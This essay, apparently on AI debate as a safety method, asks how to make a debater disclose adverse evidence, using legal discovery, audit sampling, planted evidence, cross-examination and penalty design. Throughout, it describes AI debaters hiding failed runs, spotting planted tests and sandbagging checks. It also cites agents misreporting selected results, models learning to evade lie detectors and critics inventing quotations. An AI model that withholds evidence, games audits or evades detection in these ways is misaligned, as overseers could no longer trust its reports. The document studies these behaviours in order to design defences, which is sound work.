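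But the record has to exist before anyone asks for it. In a lawsuit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, an expert for the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to narrow down which documents she would read. A magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts. The foundation objected that the prompts did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. A district judge upheld the order in November 2026. He held that prompts that determine what an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, so the foundation had none to hand over.

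Debate designers should likewise record what a debater tells its helpers. An instruction such as "send me only the passing runs" would be strong evidence of a deliberate omission.

US prosecutors now have instructions to look for gaps like these. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Attorney General told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did, and whether a choice not to store prompts and outputs was reasonable. One suggested question is whether independent staff could rebuild an AI agent's actions from the records. This would be a good standard for AI debate too, where someone with only the records should be able to list every test the debater ran.

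### What it misses

Most logs would fail that test. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* gives an illustration in which an AI agent retrieves 400 passages, discards 380 and gives an answer. Almost none of this appears in its log, because engineers decide in advance what to record, usually with debugging, cost and speed in mind. They might record only one request in 100, in which case the log would have a 96% chance of missing all four of the debater's failed runs. They might also delete records after 30 days, or record that the debater ran a test but not the result.

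The essay calls a log "the first draft of its operator's defense". This is less of a worry in AI debate because the operator is not one of the two sides, but a company that wants to advertise its debaters as honest might still prefer a log that records little.

Even a complete record leaves out what the debater learned in training or worked out without writing it down. The record can prove that the debater opened a bug report, but not that it understood why the report mattered.

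A record can reveal some gaps in the debater's search. Suppose the debater ran 20 installation tests, then started a test under heavy load and cancelled it after a minute. The cancelled test produced no result to disclose, but an opponent who saw it in the record would know what to investigate.

A program can count the test runs marked "failed" in a complete record more easily than it can identify which of 10,000 emails and bug reports undermine the claim that the update is safe.

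### How lawyers measure completeness

Lawyers have the same problem in electronic discovery, where relevant items may be scattered among hundreds of thousands of files. They use three measurements to check a search. Suppose a debater has 10,000 documents, 200 of them adverse, and hands over 500, including 160 of the adverse ones.

| Measurement | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the adverse documents that the debater handed over | 160 of 200, or 80% |
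| Precision | Share of the documents handed over that are adverse | 160 of 500, or 32% |
| Elusion | Share of the documents left behind that are adverse | 40 of 9,500, or 0.4% |

BARBRI's *Defensibility Considerations Around AI in Best-Case and Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article from a legal training company, recommends all three for any review, whether by people or machines. In the elusion test, someone estimates elusion by reading a random sample from the discarded pile. The result can sound better than it is. In this example, one in five adverse documents is missing even though the elusion rate is only 0.4%.

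The value of a sample also depends on which documents it is drawn from. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) stresses that recall applies to the entire collection and the overall effort, not just to the last tool in the process. If a helper throws out 5,000 documents before the debater sees the rest, a sample of the debater's discards will include none of those 5,000.

Real searches miss many of the documents they should find. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 that a party would have had to produce. A generative AI tool had found 87.7% of these, while contract lawyers, who read documents in an order set by older machine-learning software, had found 64.4%. Because there were only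 73 such documents, the margins of error are wide, at 78% to 94% for the AI tool and 52% to 75% for the lawyers.

The comparison is also unfair to the older method, because the lawyers could reject documents that the software had picked, while nobody filtered the AI tool's choices. When Cormack and Grossman let the lawyers filter both, the older software reached 64% and the AI tool 59.5%. Without the lawyers' filtering, the older software reached 97.2% and the AI tool 88%.

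The lawyers and the expert disagreed about which documents were relevant. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. An auditor who applied the expert's standard would find that the lawyers had left out about a third of the relevant documents, and could wrongly conclude that they had hidden them. An honest debater could be misjudged in the same way.

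### Why courts seldom order the check

Courts mostly rely on the lawyer's signature, which certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. When an AI tool decides which documents are relevant, that inquiry consists largely of writing good prompts, checking samples and keeping records of both, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out.

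That article describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in which LinkedIn used an AI tool to make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, with people checking samples. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rates and the number of human reviewers. In June 2026 the judge refused because she considered this "discovery on discovery", which courts disfavour unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. But only LinkedIn had the data needed to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs could hardly show a deficiency without the information they were asking for. The defendants who wanted to see TrueAllele's source code were in much the same position.

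Parties can avoid this by agreeing on the checks early. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* notes that the parties in another case, involving the company Cerebras, had agreed to share nearly the same figures that the *Schulte* plaintiffs failed to get. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) still considers recall and elusion important for defending an AI review, even if a court won't order a party to reveal them. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes LinkedIn's success to its sampling and validation, not to the tool itself. A designer of AI debate can include an elusion test in the rules so that no opponent has to justify asking for one.

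US courts also require a party that withholds documents as privileged to list them, with enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim. If the other side does, the judge can read the documents in private. But a dishonest party can leave a document off the list, and the court has no complete inventory to check the list against.

An activity record would provide that inventory. If it contains 20 test runs, and the debater has shown five and listed 12 as withheld, a program can report that three are missing. Someone could then inspect the withheld items in private and disclose any test result filed among the debater's strategy notes, while keeping the notes themselves hidden from its opponent.

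### How much a random sample can find

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, without further assumptions, an auditor cannot judge a debater's honesty from the quality of what it disclosed. The disclosed documents would look the same even if every discarded document were adverse, so the auditor has to sample the discarded pile.

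If 1% of the withheld items are adverse, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

An auditor that reads 300 items and finds nothing adverse can be 95% confident that the true rate of adverse items is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* clean items is roughly 3/*n*.

But 1% of 10,000 items is 100, and one adverse item may be enough to decide the debate. If only one of the 10,000 is adverse, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it.

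| Adverse items among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Choosing the sample more cleverly would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out *m* missed items in a pile of *N*, an audit has to read on the order of *N*/*m* items, even if it chooses each one based on what it has already found. Suppose an audit must clear a clean pile at least 95% of the time and a pile with one adverse item at most 5% of the time. For a clean pile of 10,000, it will have to read at least 9,000 items on average.

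So much checking is needed because the guarantee has to hold wherever the adverse item might be. An auditor with a good idea of where to look, such as in bug reports that mention heavy load, may find the item much sooner, but if it finds nothing there, it cannot offer the same guarantee.

Random sampling is much better at measuring how often a debater withholds evidence than at finding the single item that matters in a particular debate. If a debater hid one decisive item among 10,000 in each of 1,000 debates, sampling 300 items from each debate would find about 30 of the hidden items. The designer would then know that the debater withholds evidence, but would still have about 970 wrong verdicts and no way to tell which they were.

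The auditor also has to draw a new sample for each audit, after the debater has decided what to disclose. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees no longer hold if an audit's results have influenced the selection method it is supposed to check, as would happen if a debater learned from an audit in training and was then checked against the same sample.

Small samples can also burden honest parties. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that a review that must prove it reached a certain recall will usually overshoot it, and that larger samples mostly reduce the excess. If the audit sample is small, an honest debater may have to hand over a lot of marginal material to be confident of passing.

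### Planting evidence

An overseer can plant adverse items itself, for example by putting a damaging bug report in the debater's folder, and then count how many the debater discloses. It doesn't have to search for these items because it already knows where they are.

A few planted items can reveal a lot. A debater that hides 30% of the adverse items it finds will disclose all ten planted ones with probability

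$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

or just under 3%. Rarer omissions take many more planted items to catch.

| Share of adverse items the debater hides | Chance that it discloses all ten planted items | Planted items needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

These figures assume that the debater decides separately whether to disclose each item. If it discloses everything in 70% of debates and nothing in the other 30%, it will disclose all ten items planted in a single debate 70% of the time. The overseer should therefore spread the items over ten debates.

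A debater may also fail to disclose an item because it overlooked it. An honest debater that misses 5% of the items it is given will disclose all ten planted items only about 60% of the time. The overseer can use the activity record to exclude items the debater never opened. The overseer can also give the same items to a copy of the debater arguing the other side, which the items support. If this copy uses 95% of them and the original discloses only 65%, poor reading is unlikely to explain the difference.

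A similar comparison can catch omissions that leave no trace in the activity record. The overseer could ask a copy of the model, with no side to defend, what it knows about a library the update uses. If the copy describes a serious bug, the overseer can check whether the debater mentions it when arguing that the update is safe.

Planted evidence can also mislead the judge. If the overseer invents a failed test and an honest debater discloses it, the judge may reject a safe update. The overseer could discard the verdict in such debates, but it would be better to plant real failures from its own tests, since the judge ought to know about those anyway.

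Results from planted evidence apply only to evidence like the planted items. A debater that discloses ten failed tests might still withhold a weak step in its own reasoning, and that kind of evidence would be much harder to plant.

### What if the debater recognises the test?

A debater might recognise the planted items and disclose only those, while still hiding real ones. This concern is realistic, since Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it.

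Suppose a debater discloses every item it recognises as planted and hides 30% of the rest. Its chance of disclosing all ten planted items is 3% if it recognises none of them and 20% if it recognises half. If it recognises nine out of ten, the chance is 74%, and the test is close to useless. Hiding several planted items still shows a problem, but a debater may disclose them all only because it is good at spotting them. The rate at which it hides planted items is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of how often it hides other evidence.

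A test that uses planted evidence can still work if the debater suspects it, because a debater that thinks any adverse item could be planted has a reason to disclose all of them. The test fails only when the debater can tell the planted items from the real ones. The overseer can check this by giving a copy of the debater a mixture of both and asking it to sort them. If the copy does no better than chance, that is somewhat reassuring, although the copy could be doing badly on purpose.

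Training could make the problem worse. If a debater gets more reward by disclosing planted items and hiding real ones, it will learn over thousands of debates to notice small differences between them, such as a bug report with an odd date or an unusually clear description of the fault. The overseer would have to keep changing how it makes the planted items.

The overseer often doesn't need to plant failed test results, because the activity record already contains the debater's real failures and a program can count how many the debater disclosed. Planting is more useful for documents and other evidence that a program cannot easily classify.

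### Who reads the sample?

A simple program can draw a random sample, but someone has to read it and recognise which items are adverse. This is a serious difficulty when the judge is weaker than the debaters. If 1% of the pile is adverse, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of revealing nothing to a reader who recognises every adverse item, and a 22% chance if the reader recognises only half of them.

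Even trained reviewers are inconsistent about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which two professional reviewers, or two teams, went through the same documents. Of the documents that at least one marked as relevant, both marked only 16% to 35%. A single expert who later repeated the same review was more consistent, with an overlap of 60% to 81%.

One solution is to have an AI model read everything. At the recall measured in the Redgrave test, it would have about an 88% chance of flagging a single adverse item among 10,000, compared with 3% for a random sample of 300. At that test's false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 1,700 harmless items. Someone would have to review those, but a person reading at random would need to read about 8,800 items for the same chance of finding the adverse one. The real chance may be lower, because a debater could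 have described the item to make it look harmless, and an AI reader based on the same model might overlook the same things as the debater.

A classifier trained on weaker readers' decisions may also outperform those readers. Cormack and Grossman trained one on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it agreed with the expert slightly more than the lawyers did (36% overlap against 32%). The difference is small and comes from a single set of documents, so it is only a hint that a weak judge's decisions could be used to train a stronger auditor.

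The overseer can also use planted evidence to test whoever reads the discarded pile, by adding known adverse items and counting how many the reader flags. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main results assume a reader who never makes mistakes, but they extend one result to readers with a known minimum detection rate. Planted items are one way to estimate that rate.

The opponent may be the best reader of all, because it benefits from every adverse item it finds. It also benefits from exaggerating, so the judge would have to settle arguments about whether an item is really adverse. But deciding whether one bug report undermines the case for the update is much easier for a weak judge than finding that report among 10,000 others.

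## Can cross-examination show that a debater withheld evidence?

A lawyer who cannot search the other side's files can still question its witnesses. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he warned that a lawyer can use it to make the truth look false. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model a judge who suspects that one side has withheld evidence, and ask whether verdicts improve when the other side can cross-examine the first.

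### A trial where one side may be hiding something

In their numerical example, a plaintiff and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right. One piece of weak evidence always exists, and it points to the correct side 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a piece of decisive evidence, which is never wrong. Each party chooses how much to spend on searching, and a successful search finds all the evidence that exists. The parties can hide evidence but can't fake it. If neither presents any, the defendant wins.

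When the weak evidence supports the plaintiff's case and the decisive evidence does not, the plaintiff shows only the weak evidence. If the defendant has found the decisive evidence, it presents that evidence and wins. Otherwise, the judge sees exactly what an honest plaintiff with only weak evidence would have shown. A judge is in much the same position when a debater shows it five passes from a private log of 20 runs.

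The defendant's lawyer can cross-examine the plaintiff to persuade the judge that the plaintiff is hiding evidence. The answers are unreliable clues, so the lawyer cannot be certain. A true positive is a plaintiff who hid evidence and fails the questioning, and a false positive is an honest plaintiff who fails it. In redirect examination, the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the testimony. This can clear an honest plaintiff but can also help a dishonest one avoid detection.

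Fluet and Lanzi consider two types of test that are about equally good overall at telling honest plaintiffs from dishonest ones, who are hiding something. In an incriminating test, the worst answers come almost entirely from dishonest plaintiffs. In a clearing test, the best answers come almost entirely from honest plaintiffs, but the worst answer is at most five times as likely to come from a dishonest plaintiff as from an honest one.

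| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds it | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Withholding plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Incriminating test, cross-examination alone | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Incriminating test, with redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Clearing test, cross-examination alone | 76.3% | 13.3% | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
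| Clearing test, with redirect | 82.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

A judge with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time.

### Why questioning alone makes verdicts worse

The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail the test. The judge knows this, and rules against a plaintiff who fails only if that plaintiff is at least 50% likely to be in the wrong. The lawyer therefore makes the test as easy to fail as the judge will tolerate, so a plaintiff who fails is exactly 50% likely to be in the wrong.

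With the incriminating test and no redirect, of 1,000 plaintiffs who show only weak evidence and whose opponents show nothing, about 828 are honest and 172 are hiding decisive evidence. In total, 510 fail the questioning: 364 of the honest plaintiffs and 146 of the others. Because weak evidence is right 70% of the time, about 255 of the honest plaintiffs who fail deserved to win, which is half of the 510. The judge therefore makes as many mistakes by ruling against everyone who fails as by ruling for them, although some mistakes now favour the defendant instead of the plaintiff.

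The fall from 76.8% to 73.7% therefore comes entirely from both sides searching less. Roughly 1.3 points come from the defendant, which searches less because questioning gives it another way to win. The other 1.8 come from the plaintiff, because even honest evidence may no longer be enough to win.

In this model, the lawyer questions the plaintiff even when it knows the plaintiff is honest because its client has found the evidence and seen that there is nothing more. Fluet and Lanzi acknowledge that this would be unethical and possibly illegal. Their conclusions about the value of questioning stay the same in a version where the lawyer refuses to do it. An AI debater rewarded only for winning would not refuse on ethical grounds.

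### What redirect changes

Cross-examiners traditionally avoid asking "one question too many", the question that lets a witness explain an answer that sounded bad. On redirect, the witness's own lawyer can ask it. If the cross-examiner has used a test that half of all plaintiffs fail, the plaintiff's lawyer can pick out the mildest failures and show that most of those plaintiffs are innocent. In the model, redirect matters mainly because the cross-examiner expects this response and uses a stricter standard of proof from the start.

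With the incriminating test, only about 41 honest plaintiffs and 82 dishonest ones in 1,000 fail. The judge catches a smaller share of the dishonest plaintiffs, but is right about 77% of the time when ruling against someone who failed. The result would be the same if the judge chose the questions, provided the judge could use the same tests. This suggests another safeguard for debates, in which debaters could submit questions to a neutral AI model that chooses the most useful ones. One proposal in the United States for university hearings on sexual assault would have given a neutral examiner this role, with the accused submitting the questions.

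Even with redirect, correct decisions rise by only 0.6 points with the incriminating test and fall by 0.8 with the clearing test, because the plaintiff still searches less than it would without questioning. Mandatory disclosure can discourage searching in the same way.

### Questioning copies of a debater

Unlike a court witness, an AI debater can be copied, and Barnes and colleagues used this in their 2019 debate rules. Their rules let a debater put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has not seen what happened since, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the current argument.

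Questioning earlier copies of a debater was meant to deal with ambiguity. In one physics debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The dishonest side sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air, and sometimes just the ice. If an earlier copy chooses either meaning, one step of the argument becomes false. If different copies give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

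Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define cross-examination as questioning independent copies of a debater that cannot communicate. They note that a designer can easily make such a copy by removing the earlier debate messages from the model's context. In their theory, cross-examination lets one debater write out an entire computation, the other point to a single mistake, and the judge check only that step.

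Withheld evidence is harder to expose than a mistaken step. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't rely on that claim later, so evasion weakens its case. But a debater hiding four failed test runs never wants to mention them, so evading questions about them doesn't weaken its case. Their argument also assumes that the two debaters, being copies, know the same things, whereas an opponent that has never seen the test log doesn't know where the contradiction is.

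The best copy to question is one saved after the tests finished and before the debate began. If the designer removes too much context, the copy will no longer have the log and can truthfully deny knowing of any failures. If the tests finished before the designer assigned the sides, a copy saved between those two steps would also have no side to defend.

Asking several copies of a debater the same question and comparing their answers is a poor way to detect a lie if the question is simple. Copies that are hiding failed runs can all say "no failed runs" without consulting each other. It is harder for them to lie consistently about details. If the debater claims that it ran only five tests, the opponent can ask three copies why it stopped at five. Honest copies can look up the reason, but dishonest copies have to invent one, and their answers may differ. Even so, copies of one model will probably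 invent similar stories more often than human witnesses would, so agreement between them is weak evidence of honesty.

Disagreement between copies can also be misleading. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up pointed out that two honest copies could answer a sufficiently obscure question differently. Commenters also raised the possibility that copies would learn to answer "yes" to everything, which a designer could detect by asking half of them the question in reverse.

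The 2019 rules also allowed a debater to ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it liked. This could produce many false positives. Suppose that 2% of the time, a copy of an honest debater wrongly says it has a failed run, and that 10% of the time, a copy of a debater with real failures admits them.

| Rule for failing the questioning | Honest debaters who fail | Withholding debaters who fail |
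|---|---|---|
| At least one admission in ten answers | 18% | 65% |
| At least two admissions in ten answers | 1.6% | 26% |

An opponent that can show a single answer will prefer the looser rule. The debater can respond with a kind of redirect, showing the judge all ten answers. It could also ask the copy that made the admission to identify the failed run in the log, which a merely confused copy could not do.

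### How a direct question turns an omission into a lie

A debater that shows five passing runs of an update and omits four failed ones has said nothing false. But its opponent can ask, "Do you hold any failed run of this update? Answer yes or no." If the debater says yes, it has revealed that there were failures, and the opponent can ask how many. If it says no, it has lied, and a single failed run in the log is enough to prove it, whether or not the failures were important enough to mention.

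Direct questions can make people more forthcoming, but they don't always elicit the truth. In two negotiation studies, one with 80 people and the other with 74 pairs, Schweitzer and Croson (1999, *Curtailing Deception*) found that direct questions were particularly good at reducing lies of omission but may have increased outright lies. In deception research described by the National Communication Association, a US scholarly society, about a third of the participants who had cheated confessed when an interviewer asked about it, although this depended on how the interviewer asked.

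*Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) found that people in face-to-face recruitment meetings disclosed more undesirable information when a question assumed there was a problem than when it assumed there was none or didn't mention one. So "Which of your runs failed?" should work better than "Your runs all passed, didn't they?" The effect came from the impression that the questioner was assertive and knowledgeable. But an AI debater may know that its opponent has never seen the log, in which case the bluff would not work. The wording can also be unfair to an honest debater, since a judge who hears "Which of your runs failed?" may assume that some did.

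A rule requiring yes-or-no answers needs a way to deal with evasion. In early debates without such rules, Barnes and colleagues saw a dishonest debater pretend not to understand a question and reply with a new one. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses a stricter standard in tests where AI agents trade on inside knowledge of a merger and conceal it. When a manager asks whether the agents knew about the merger beforehand, a grader that knows the truth marks an answer as deceptive if it would leave the manager believing the agents did not know, even if only by omission. A debate judge could similarly treat any unclear answer as a yes, as long as the debater has had time to check its files.

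A complete activity record already shows the failed runs, so questions are more useful for evidence the record would miss, such as what the debater learned in training. Questions also help probes and other lie-detection methods, because a false "no" is a lie they might detect. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of debate in which each side can inspect the internal workings of earlier versions of its opponent and present what it finds. An opponent able to do this could examine a copy of the debater as it denied having any failures.

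### When the opponent does not know what to ask

A debater can answer a badly worded question truthfully and reveal nothing. For example, if a helper model keeps the log, the debater may be able to say that it does not "hold" any failed run. The question should therefore cover everyone who worked for the debater, just as the prosecutor's duty covers everyone who worked for the prosecution.

Asking about "failed" runs can also miss withheld evidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test by Owen in which AI research agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Once Owen removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. If an opponent had asked those agents whether any runs had failed,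 they might have honestly answered "no", because the discarded runs had worked but scored lower. The useful questions would have been how many runs they did and how they chose among them.

The judge would learn very little from a broader question, such as "Do you know of anything that would lower the judge's confidence in your case?", because almost every honest debater knows of something and would have to answer yes. An honest debater that answered no because it thought a problem was trivial might look like a liar. Narrow questions are easier to check, but they don't cover anything the opponent didn't think of.

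A designer could require every debater to answer a standard list of questions about the number of runs, the worst result, cancelled tests and known bugs in the software the update depends on. This would also limit a problem raised by *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), that a model's answers can steer which questions come next. For example, a debater could admit to a misaligned button to make its opponent use up its remaining questions on that. The opponent should still be able to add its own questions, because debaters would see the standard list thousands of times in training and could learn to keep adverse evidence outside what it covers.

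If a debater falsely denies withholding evidence and nobody detects it, the denial may be worse than silence because the opponent might stop looking, as the Supreme Court feared in *Bagley*. Questions also cannot reveal a flaw that the debater itself cannot find, as in an obfuscated argument.

### Where AI debate departs from the model

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the defendant can search for the same evidence as the plaintiff, but a debater has no chance of finding an opponent's private test log. Setting the defendant's chance of finding the evidence to zero in their formulas gives 73.9% correct decisions without questioning. With the incriminating test, cross-examination alone gives 70.9% and adding redirect gives 76.3%. With the clearing test, questioning with redirect gives 75.1%. Questioning with redirect therefore helps more when only one side has the evidence. It adds 2.4 percentage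 points with the incriminating test, compared with 0.6 in the original example, and it now helps with the clearing test as well. Cross-examination alone still makes correct decisions less likely.

The cost of searching may also matter less in AI debate, because a designer can keep debaters from searching less by paying for the tests or having a neutral program run a fixed set of them. If both parties in the original example searched as much as they do without questioning, the share of correct decisions would stay at 76.8% with cross-examination alone. Adding redirect would raise it to about 78.1% with the incriminating test and 77.3% with the clearing test.

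The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the plaintiff, who may hide evidence, answers every question truthfully. An AI debater rewarded for winning has no reason to do that. If nobody could catch a lie, dishonest debaters would give the same answers as honest ones, and a sensible judge would learn nothing from the questioning. But questioning could be more accurate than the model allows if the judge could check the answers against a reliable record. Fluet and Lanzi note that nobody would have an incentive to withhold evidence if questioning could detect withholding without error. Their model also has no penalty for withholding, but a designer of AI debate can add one.

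AI debaters can also answer far more questions than a human witness. This should make cross-examination more informative if the judge sees all the answers, but more misleading if the opponent chooses which ones to show.

The judge in the model knows exactly how often honest plaintiffs fail and allows for it. A real judge may treat failure as proof of withholding. The questioner could then use a test that everyone fails, and in the original example only 67.7% of decisions would be correct. This is a particular concern with weaker AI judges, which gained less from debates than people did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A designer can at least measure the false positive rate by having opponents question debaters whose complete logs contain no failures. The designer can then give the judge that rate before it decides what a bad answer means.

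## What rewards and penalties would make disclosure pay?

A debater that cares only about its reward will disclose adverse evidence if hiding it earns less on average than disclosing it. Daughety and Reinganum worked out a similar condition for prosecutors. They assumed that prosecutors have consciences and that investigators never convict an honest prosecutor, neither of which a designer of AI debate can count on.

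### How large the penalty has to be

Let *a* be the share of debates the designer audits, *d* the share of omissions an audit detects, and *f* its false positive rate. *P* is the penalty and *G* the gain from omission, both measured in wins. A debater that omits evidence pays *adP* on average. One that discloses everything still pays *afP*, because audits make mistakes. Disclosure is therefore at least as good as omission when

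$$a(d-f)P \ge G$$

Suppose omission raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The designer audits 10% of debates, and the audits catch half of all omissions and wrongly convict 5% of honest debaters. Then

$$P \ge \frac{0.20}{0.10 \times (0.50 - 0.05)} \approx 4.4$$

so the penalty must be about 4.4 times the value of a win. An honest debater then loses about 2% of a win per debate to wrongful penalties.

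| Debates audited | Omissions caught | Honest debaters wrongly convicted | Penalty needed, in wins | Honest debater's average loss, as a share of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% | 0.44 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 4.1 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 40 | 20% |

More audits allow a smaller penalty but do not reduce the honest debater's average loss, which depends on how accurate the audits are. In the last row, an honest debater loses as much to wrongful penalties as a dishonest one gains by withholding evidence.

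Frequent audits have another advantage in training. With the original numbers, only 5% of omissions lead to a penalty, so 20 omissions in a row have a 36% chance of going unpunished. If they do, training on those debates would reinforce omission. Where a program can compare a debater's disclosures with a complete activity record, it can check every debate, and a penalty slightly above 0.2 wins would be enough to deter omission.

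If all honest debaters lose the same 2% to mistaken audits, the loss does not change which behaviour earns the most. But if the honest debaters wrongly convicted are mostly those that ran only five tests or collected a lot of documents, training will discourage those habits.

The 20-point gain is also only an average. For a debater with four failures in its log, omission might turn a certain loss into a certain win, and deterring it would take a penalty of 22 wins. A penalty of 4.4 wins would deter minor omissions but not decisive ones. The designer could instead set the penalty at about 22 times the change in the debater's chance of winning, estimated by restoring the missing evidence and running the judge again. An omission that made no difference would then carry almost no penalty, so a small minimum would still be needed.

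### Detection rates fall when debaters learn

The condition assumes a fixed detection rate. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a model can adapt. They trained small language models on conversations in which, for example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened and the model's notes record an incident. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction *d* of lies, a lie is worth 2 − 3*d* on average, so honesty should earn the higher reward when the detector catches more than a third of lies.

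Models trained by trying out their own answers mostly deceived when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. In some runs they deceived more than 85% of the time, because they had learned to tell lies the detector missed. Another method, which trains on a fixed set of answers and so explores less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Keeping the model closer to an honest earlier version also reduced deception.

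Debaters would probably learn by trial and error, which is the riskier method. The designer should therefore keep measuring the detection rate on debaters that have already trained against the audit, for example by planting fresh evidence.

The experiment also measures the trade-off between missed lies and false positives. When Cundy and Gleave raised the detector's false positive rate from zero to 25%, the share of lies it caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%. With the 10% audit rate and 20-point gain used above, the penalty would have to be 5.7 wins at the zero rate, and honest debaters would lose nothing. At the 25% rate, a penalty of 2.7 wins would be enough, but an honest debater would lose nearly 7% of a win per debate on average. These figures are for answers that contradict the model's notes, such as denying the incident, and selection would probably be harder to detect.

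### Losing the debate, assuming the worst, or a separate score

The simplest penalty is to make a debater lose the debate if an audit finds an omission. Suppose an honest debater wins 50% of the time and one that omits evidence wins 70%. With the original audit, forfeits reduce these figures to 49.75% and 66.5%, so a debater still wins more often by omitting evidence. The designer would have to audit about 62% of debates to remove that advantage. If disclosing the evidence would mean certain defeat, forfeiture cannot deter omission unless detection is certain, because the debater would lose by disclosing anyway.

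Alternatively, the judge could assume that the missing evidence was bad. If the judge guesses its contents correctly, the debater ends up where disclosure would have put it. That cancels the gain from hiding evidence only in the 5% of cases where the audit succeeds, so it reduces the average gain from 20 points to 19. Assuming something worse than the truth would deter more, but it would be very harsh on an honest debater that ran five tests and is wrongly found to have hidden 15 failures. The assumption is most useful when a debater has destroyed its records, since the judge can look at any evidence the audit has found.

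A separate score for candour can be set higher than the value of a win, and it gives even a debater that expects to lose a reason to be candid. Designers already combine separate scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded debaters based on the judge's verdict, subtracted points for exceeding a word limit, and replaced the whole reward with −1 if a debater did not format its reasoning correctly.

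Debaters can receive a bonus for passing an audit instead of a penalty for failing one. The difference in score between honest and dishonest debaters is the same, so the same condition applies. But the designer should not reward each piece of adverse evidence, because a debater could run tests that are bound to fail and collect a reward for each.

When an audit finds real evidence, the best response is to judge the debate again with that evidence included, which corrects the verdict, and to lower the candour score, which provides the deterrent.

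### Why the opponent would accuse honest debaters

In a win-or-lose contest, the opponent benefits from a finding of withholding whether or not it is true.

Telling the opponent to accuse only when it has good reason is unlikely to help for long. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both a solver of maths problems and a critic of the solutions. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. They instructed the critic either to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, or to argue against every solution. Under both instructions, the critics conceded often at the start of training and rarely by the end.

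When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level it had with the normal judge, although the solver began using capital letters and accusing the critic. Anyone designing a disclosure rule should therefore expect false accusations and give the accused a chance to answer.

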